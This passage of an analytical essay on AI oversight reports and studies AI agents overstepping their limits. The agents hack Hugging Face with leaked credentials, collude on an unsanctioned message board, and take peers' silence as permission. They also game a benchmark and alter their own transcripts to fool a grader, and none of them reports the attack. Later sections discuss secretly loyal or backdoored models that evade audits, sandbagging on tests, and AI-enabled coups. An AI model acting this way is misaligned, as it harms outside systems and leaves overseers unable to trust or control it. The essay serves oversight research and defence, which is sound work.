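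Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. Late on July 8, one of them left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

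Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted the flags for full marks, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such grader. The agents spent the following days trying to fool it anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the supposed grader worked.

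On July 10, agent 38148c found valid Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, it obtained private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Hundreds dropped other projects to take part. By that afternoon, the agents were running their own commands inside Hugging Face's systems, and they later downloaded four private code repositories.

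At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know which. The attack had already dwindled when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] ("[big]" replaces something OpenAI redacted). The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] then handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

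No human had given PHASEONE[big] any authority over other agents. Its position depended on peers accepting its assignments and on a budget that OpenAI had set to see what agents could do with more time. Anyone who traced its authority back, as the LessWrong scheme requires, would have found that it came from another agent. If the other agents had had a list of the authority humans had granted, they could have seen that the assignments matched nothing on it. They had no such list, and their training in teamwork may have led them to treat a peer's message as a proper instruction.

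The agents also developed rules. They named "owners" for shared tools, declared "holds" that told others to wait, and let one another veto plans. When one owner stopped responding, a second agent announced a countdown, received no veto and took over the job. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan, then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published digital keys so that others could check who had signed a message. At least one agent still acted on a signature without checking it.

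These rules kept the project in order but did nothing for the humans who had set the task. One agent that had obtained cloud credentials reasoned that no hold was in force and that the board did not prohibit using them. No human had given it permission, but it took its peers' silence as permission.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. One of them, KAM1196A, reasoned that "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment. KAM1196A seems to have gone ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not sure.

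Agents other than PHASEONE[big] led the attack on Hugging Face, and most participants did not need orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the grader, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Voting out PHASEONE[big] would probably have changed little, since it seems to have lost interest in the attack while others carried on. The 11 agents that the AI system ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell. But so many other agents stopped with them that the loss of the coordinators may not have caused the fall.

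### One refusal, one veto and no reports

The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from 38148c, which objected to misleading a person even though it had found the credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face.

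A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to contact anyone and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

Many agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and many also wanted to help their "peers". They freely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but it treated the other agents' participation as a reason to join, when it might have been a reason to raise the alarm: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

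If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, there would be about a six-in-a-million chance that none reported it. None did, so either each agent's chance was far lower or their decisions were not independent. Both are likely, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages. One honest member may be enough to expose a plot in a group of 20, but here no member of a group sixty times as large did so. A removal vote would have helped even less. At a 70% threshold, the attackers among those 533 agents could have expelled every objector, while the objectors could not have expelled anyone.

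However, OpenAI had not asked the agents to audit one another, offered them a reward for reporting or given them an obvious way to do it. The agents also met most of the conditions under which Drexler expects collusion to be easy. The incident is strong evidence against relying on agents to restrain one another unprompted, but weaker evidence against a system that gives them that job. A reporting address that every agent can reach would be very easy to provide, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used it.

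### From a message to its author

The records were far more useful than the agents' peers. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To test how complete these records were, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for who wrote them. The searching agents found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and identified who probably wrote six more.

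The chains of thought also helped establish motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts suggest that about 60% of the agents that joined during the busiest hour were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. These motives overlap, because a transcript could serve either purpose. Hugging Face's own logs would have recorded the same downloads in both cases.

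The investigators' findings depended on who had selected the records. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost everything from agents that had used the board. The investigators discovered only then that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts, and that an earlier search for deception had missed this. An auditor at the delivery company should therefore take logs directly from storage instead of accepting a selection from the team that runs the agents.

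### Altered transcripts

Agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so those parts do not match what the agents' computers did. In one test, an agent appeared to ask for the word "REAL", but the recorded reply was "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments like this one. There were probably more, because their AI classifier missed some known cases and more skilful forgeries would be harder to spot.

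A hash chain would not have exposed these alterations, because the entries were false from the start. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success. The message board may have been more vulnerable, because by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't change much there, but can't rule it out.

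The agents wrote openly in their chain of thought about faking their transcripts, apparently because they did not expect the grader to read it. The chain of thought therefore helped to expose false entries in the record of actions, which is normally easier to confirm than reasoning. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might be less frank.

Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but a false entry would mislead a person who relied on it just as much.

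OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigation, because Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a separate record. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

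### Auditors from the same model

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, or roughly $300 per transcript. Most transcripts were too long for them to read, often many millions of tokens, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was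 deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Relying on Sol was a weak arrangement on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology, but it was the only practical one, because the investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Rechecking a sample with another developer's model would have been a useful test, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to show a competitor's model its agents' reasoning.

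The human investigators were more independent and took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their claims about what the agents did. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI handled the warnings.

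### Recorded in May, understood in July

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team observed some of this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the software store, where they had gained administrator rights | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
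| July 8 | Started the new message board | None reported |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out |
| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the company cut off the agents on July 13, so it noticed within about two days of their first commands on its servers. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until July 20, nine days after those first commands. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI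 discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

AI used by Hugging Face helped to catch the agents. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used a language model to sort its security signals, and that combining those signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the leading models' safety filters blocked some of this analysis, so Hugging Face turned to a model called GLM. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without its cybersecurity filters. A company that plans to use AI auditors should find out beforehand whether safety filters will stop them from analysing evidence of a crime.

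OpenAI's response to the earlier alerts is more worrying than its slowness in July. In June, responders had already linked the suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using a message board, but on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop it. In the earlier calculation, *d* was high enough in June, but *r* was close to zero. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

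OpenAI now monitors more of its agents' reasoning, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for, and an alert is useful only if somebody stops the agents. A new rule may therefore matter more, under which OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

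### How unusual was this test?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The missing safeguards made it even more unusual. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when given the standard instructions and software from its coding product. This is encouraging, but judging by the average can underestimate the risk when agents share what they find. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. Even if only seven agents had taken part instead of 700, one might have been enough to get the others in.

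The figure of over 90% covers only agents that had already found the message board, most of which were stuck on impossible tasks. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The others may have behaved well, or may never have found the board.

However, agents had been improvising message boards since May, while training on different work. The first known request on one came from an agent that needed a missing file from a protein database. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have reportedly set up similar boards.

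Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work too. For example, the delivery company may one night tell its purchasing and scheduling agents to finish a run when neither provider has a machine to rent. The two agents would have far less hacking ability and far fewer peers than OpenAI's agents did, but they would need only a shared folder to start leaving each other notes.

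## Would these checks expose people who use AI to seize power?

A human can also plan a power grab and have an agent carry it out. Suppose the delivery company's head of operations wants a reserve of computers for his own business. He tells the purchasing agent to open the account at the second provider and approves every login it requests. The LessWrong scheme requires all authority to trace back to a human, and here it does. The agent's chain of thought contains no plot, because the agent is only following instructions. If the scheduling agent reports the idle machines, its report goes to the head of operations.

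*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes the same problem at the scale of a country. It argues that AI systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. These dangers depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out.

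### Why plotters have needed other people

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explains how a small part of an army can seize power. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. Some call the senior officers together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it.

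Trustworthy records could spoil a coup that relies on bluffing about its support. Officers who could see that only a tenth of the army had joined would have much less reason to go along. But plotters need to bluff only because they need other people's cooperation, and each of Forethought's three risk factors reduces that need.

One way to seize power is with a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order or leak it, but a leader could replace them with systems trained to obey. Votes among the systems would not help, because if one person chooses and instructs them all, a vote just counts that person's opinion many times. Logs would record the orders, but the leader may not need to hide them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president openly announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives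 first. The press protests and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, with few people left inside the government who could refuse.

Forethought proposes building the refusal into AI systems. It says they should follow the law, and that orders to large groups of military systems should pass through several officers or need several people's approval. This seems right, though Forethought admits that nobody knows how a system should act in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

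Exclusive access to the most capable systems weakens mutual auditing. Auditors who use last year's models may not understand what this year's are doing, and an executive could tell a new model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. An agent that runs outside the scheme has no log entries and no seat that a vote could take away. Forethought recommends sharing the strongest systems with auditors, employees and legislators from all the major parties, and buying military systems from several developers. Sharing hacking ability widely would also help criminals, so Forethought suggests giving only a short list of trusted bodies access to dangerous abilities.

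### A loyalty that the auditors missed

The remaining risk factor is secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. If AI systems had replaced all of a company's human engineers, the chief executive could order those systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. The company might then sell the secretly loyal systems to the army.

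Davidson thinks people could seize power if about 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing during a confusing crisis. The loyal systems would be too few to win a removal vote, but they wouldn't need one. His example also casts doubt on the otherwise sensible safety rule that an agent should stop when it is unsure who is in charge, because if all the honest systems stop at once, none are left to oppose the dishonest ones.

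Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained small versions of Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician under a narrow condition. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new conversations that met the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the loyalty appeared at most once in 100 conversations.

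The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, including asking directly and writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to finish. Even when the auditors knew what condition triggered the behaviour, none of the techniques worked unless they also knew which politician to ask about. When they did know the politician, the best result for any technique and model was 17%. An automated auditing agent also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones without knowing the politician.

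Checking the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they seemed. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, or about three per sample on average, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share.

These were small, older models, and the audits did not examine their internal activity. A loyalty broad enough for running a coup would also have to affect a model's behaviour in more situations, giving auditors more chances to detect it. But a plotter might need far less planted data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a simpler hidden behaviour, set off by a fixed trigger. If 250 documents were hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.025% chance of including one.

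The results suggest logging how developers make a model as well as what it does afterwards. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. An executive could hand over a copy with the incriminating parts removed, so the company should file fingerprints of the data with an outsider before training begins. Forethought also proposes fingerprinting the finished model and storing the fingerprint in several places. That would expose later tampering, but not disloyalty already present in the model when it was fingerprinted.

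### Who holds the keys?

Votes, logs and auditors all fail if one person controls them. At the delivery company, the head of operations could stop anyone else from reading the log, lower the threshold for removing agents, switch off the auditor that compares payments with grants, and cancel the login of any agent that complains. The last two steps alone would be enough to hide the second account.

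Dividing these powers among several holders would make the plot harder. For a large AI developer, the division might look like this.

| Power | If the company holds every key | If several parties hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Executives decide who sees what | The developer and an outside auditor each keep a full copy, and users can read entries about their own accounts |
| Change the voting rules | Executives can do it at any time | The developer and a regulator must both agree, and users get notice so that they can withdraw their votes first |
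| Switch off an auditor | Executives can do it alone | Only a court can do it, after hearing from the auditor |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Executives decide | The developer or the regulator can suspend an agent alone, but restoring it takes both |

In the divided arrangement, any one party can stop an agent, but two must agree to give it more power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given party is part of a plot. If the two parties are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are corrupt and would approve the change. But if the plotter appointed the regulator, the parties aren't independent, and the chance may be close to 10%.

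For this reason, no single division suits every suspect. A regulator is a useful check on a chief executive, but it may answer to a president who is planning to stay in office illegally. The courts, opposition legislators and the developer would be better checks on a president. Forethought points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. That is a real obstacle, though a determined government could threaten the supplier or change the law.

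Dividing the keys also causes delays and mistakes. If four parties can each suspend a service, and each does so wrongly once every two years, customers lose the service twice a year on average. A party with that power could also use it to demand favours.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards while seizing power. But it argues that other powerful people would resist some of the removals, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. The second argument is plausible for an executive who would have to corrupt an auditor and a regulator before he could begin, but it is less reassuring about a leader who is already committed. Removing a safeguard is itself a warning, and it often comes before any warning from the agents' actions, so the outside copy of the log should record every change to the rules and every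 auditor switched off.

### After the alarm

An alarm about an executive has to reach someone the executive can't overrule or dismiss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts could stop a rogue agent, but an executive who had ordered the suspicious activity could tell the staff to let it continue. The recipient also needs the authority to suspend the activity and a deadline for deciding, because a plot may succeed while people are still discussing it. If each of the three conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, 51% of alarms lead to a timely stop. A second, independent channel that is equally reliable would raise that to 76%.

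Someone also has to be willing to raise the alarm. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the first two names on the 2025 position paper about monitoring models' reasoning, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A company could reduce that fear by naming an outside recipient in advance and agreeing that contacting that person would never count as a leak.

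Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when anyone asks them for help with a coup. An AI system can't be sacked for reporting, but it could raise many false alarms. If people send a model 100 million requests a day and it wrongly reports one in a million, the recipient gets 100 false reports a day, many of them perhaps about novelists and history students. The recipient would need enough staff to sort them quickly.

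The response should be narrow enough that people are willing to use it. If an auditor finds signs of a planted loyalty in a new model, pausing its training and blocking new deployments for a few days is expensive but reversible. Switching off every military system that the developer has supplied might leave a country defenceless, and a plotter could raise a false alarm to bring that about. If nobody responds by the deadline, the pause on training should continue, but it should need a court's approval to last beyond a week or so. Otherwise, the power to suspend could become a way of seizing control.

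### What the law and the companies promise

Existing law covers a small part of this. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

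The duties can help investigate an unfair rejection or an accident, but they are poorly suited to a power grab. The Act leaves the logs with the companies, one of which may be the suspect, and a secretly loyal system could behave well for much longer than six months. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that matter most in a coup. The delivery company's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk either. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028.

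Until such laws apply, outside scrutiny depends mostly on promises. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026 that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee.

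Anthropic has since begun to do this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced such access for METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to the redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

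These are better terms than the companies first wanted. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic gives other evaluators less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The architecture matters because it partly determines whether a model has to write down long reasoning or can do it unseen. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share the architecture when there is a strong reason.

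Clubic also describes Anthropic's comparison with banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for an authority that can give it orders. Anthropic chose METR, and the terms Reuters describes cover access and publication but don't include the power to suspend anything. If METR found that an executive had tampered with a model, it could publish the finding, but someone else would have to stop the executive.

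Evaluators can also have a financial interest in the companies they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first embedded evaluator, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it has too much to lose to be a good choice for investigating Anthropic's executives.

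### Reasons that nobody can follow

Even a well-funded auditor with every key could fail if the system it audits thinks too differently from it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job under a constitution, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans can override the system, and it tries to do what they asked. He concludes that humans still couldn't hold it to account properly.

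Rost separates two reasons people might fail to understand a system. A system is opaque if people lack the tools or permission to see its reasoning. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy. A system is incomprehensible if people could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it. Better tools can fix opacity, but they can't remove the limits of human understanding that make a system incomprehensible.

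Accountability usually has three parts: people can see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and penalize it. In existing institutions these work fairly independently. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can question its governor and later choose a different one. Rost argues that all three weaken at once if a system is far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. Institutions would then fail in the same way, much like the reviewers who all had the same blind spot.

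The problem would also help a person trying to seize power. A president with exclusive access to such a system could justify emergency powers with an analysis that no judge could evaluate. The judges would have to accept the analysis, reject it without understanding it, or ask another AI system.

Rost takes seriously the reply that it might be enough to judge the system by its results, and traces it to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already had good reason to do. People can check that from a track record without understanding how the authority reaches its decisions. But a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it, and change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess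 the outcomes.

Critics might also say that Rost's conclusion is built into his test. He takes his standards from democratic theory, so a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. Those results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent system could pass it.

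Rost considers only a single system, but he says that several systems with different goals, each checking the others, might change the analysis. They would remove the single point of failure. People would still have to decide which system to believe when the systems disagreed, so the objection is weaker but still applies.

Some checks also require very little understanding of the reasoning behind an action. A clerk can see whether two officials signed an order, whether a login has a matching grant of access, or whether a model's fingerprint has changed. Rost would answer that a formal power to override a system does little if the system can get around it. These simple checks are therefore strongest now, while people still control the machines.

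These checks would not catch every loss of control, though. Rost describes legislatures giving a capable system authority over one area after another because it performs well. Each grant would be lawful, and the log would contain a matching approval for every power the system used.

Rose Hadshar, another of the researchers behind the coup report, worries about this kind of gradual change. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a future in which elections continue but a small group with the best AI systems makes the decisions that matter. She doubts that checks that evolved at human speed over centuries will carry over by themselves. She thinks audits for secret loyalties would help with only part of the problem and could backfire by helping one plotter at another's expense. She is more hopeful about giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists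 access to the best AI systems.

Hadshar thinks checks and balances should help keep the whole system decent, both among equals and between the strong and the weak, as well as keep any one person from becoming too powerful. Between a government and its citizens, that requires good information in both directions and some leverage on each side. Logs and audits supply information, but much of the citizens' leverage comes from their work and the taxes they pay on it, and AI could take over that work. The delivery company's drivers can strike if they learn from the log what the head of operations has done. If agents drove the vans, the drivers could still read the log but would have no work to withhold.
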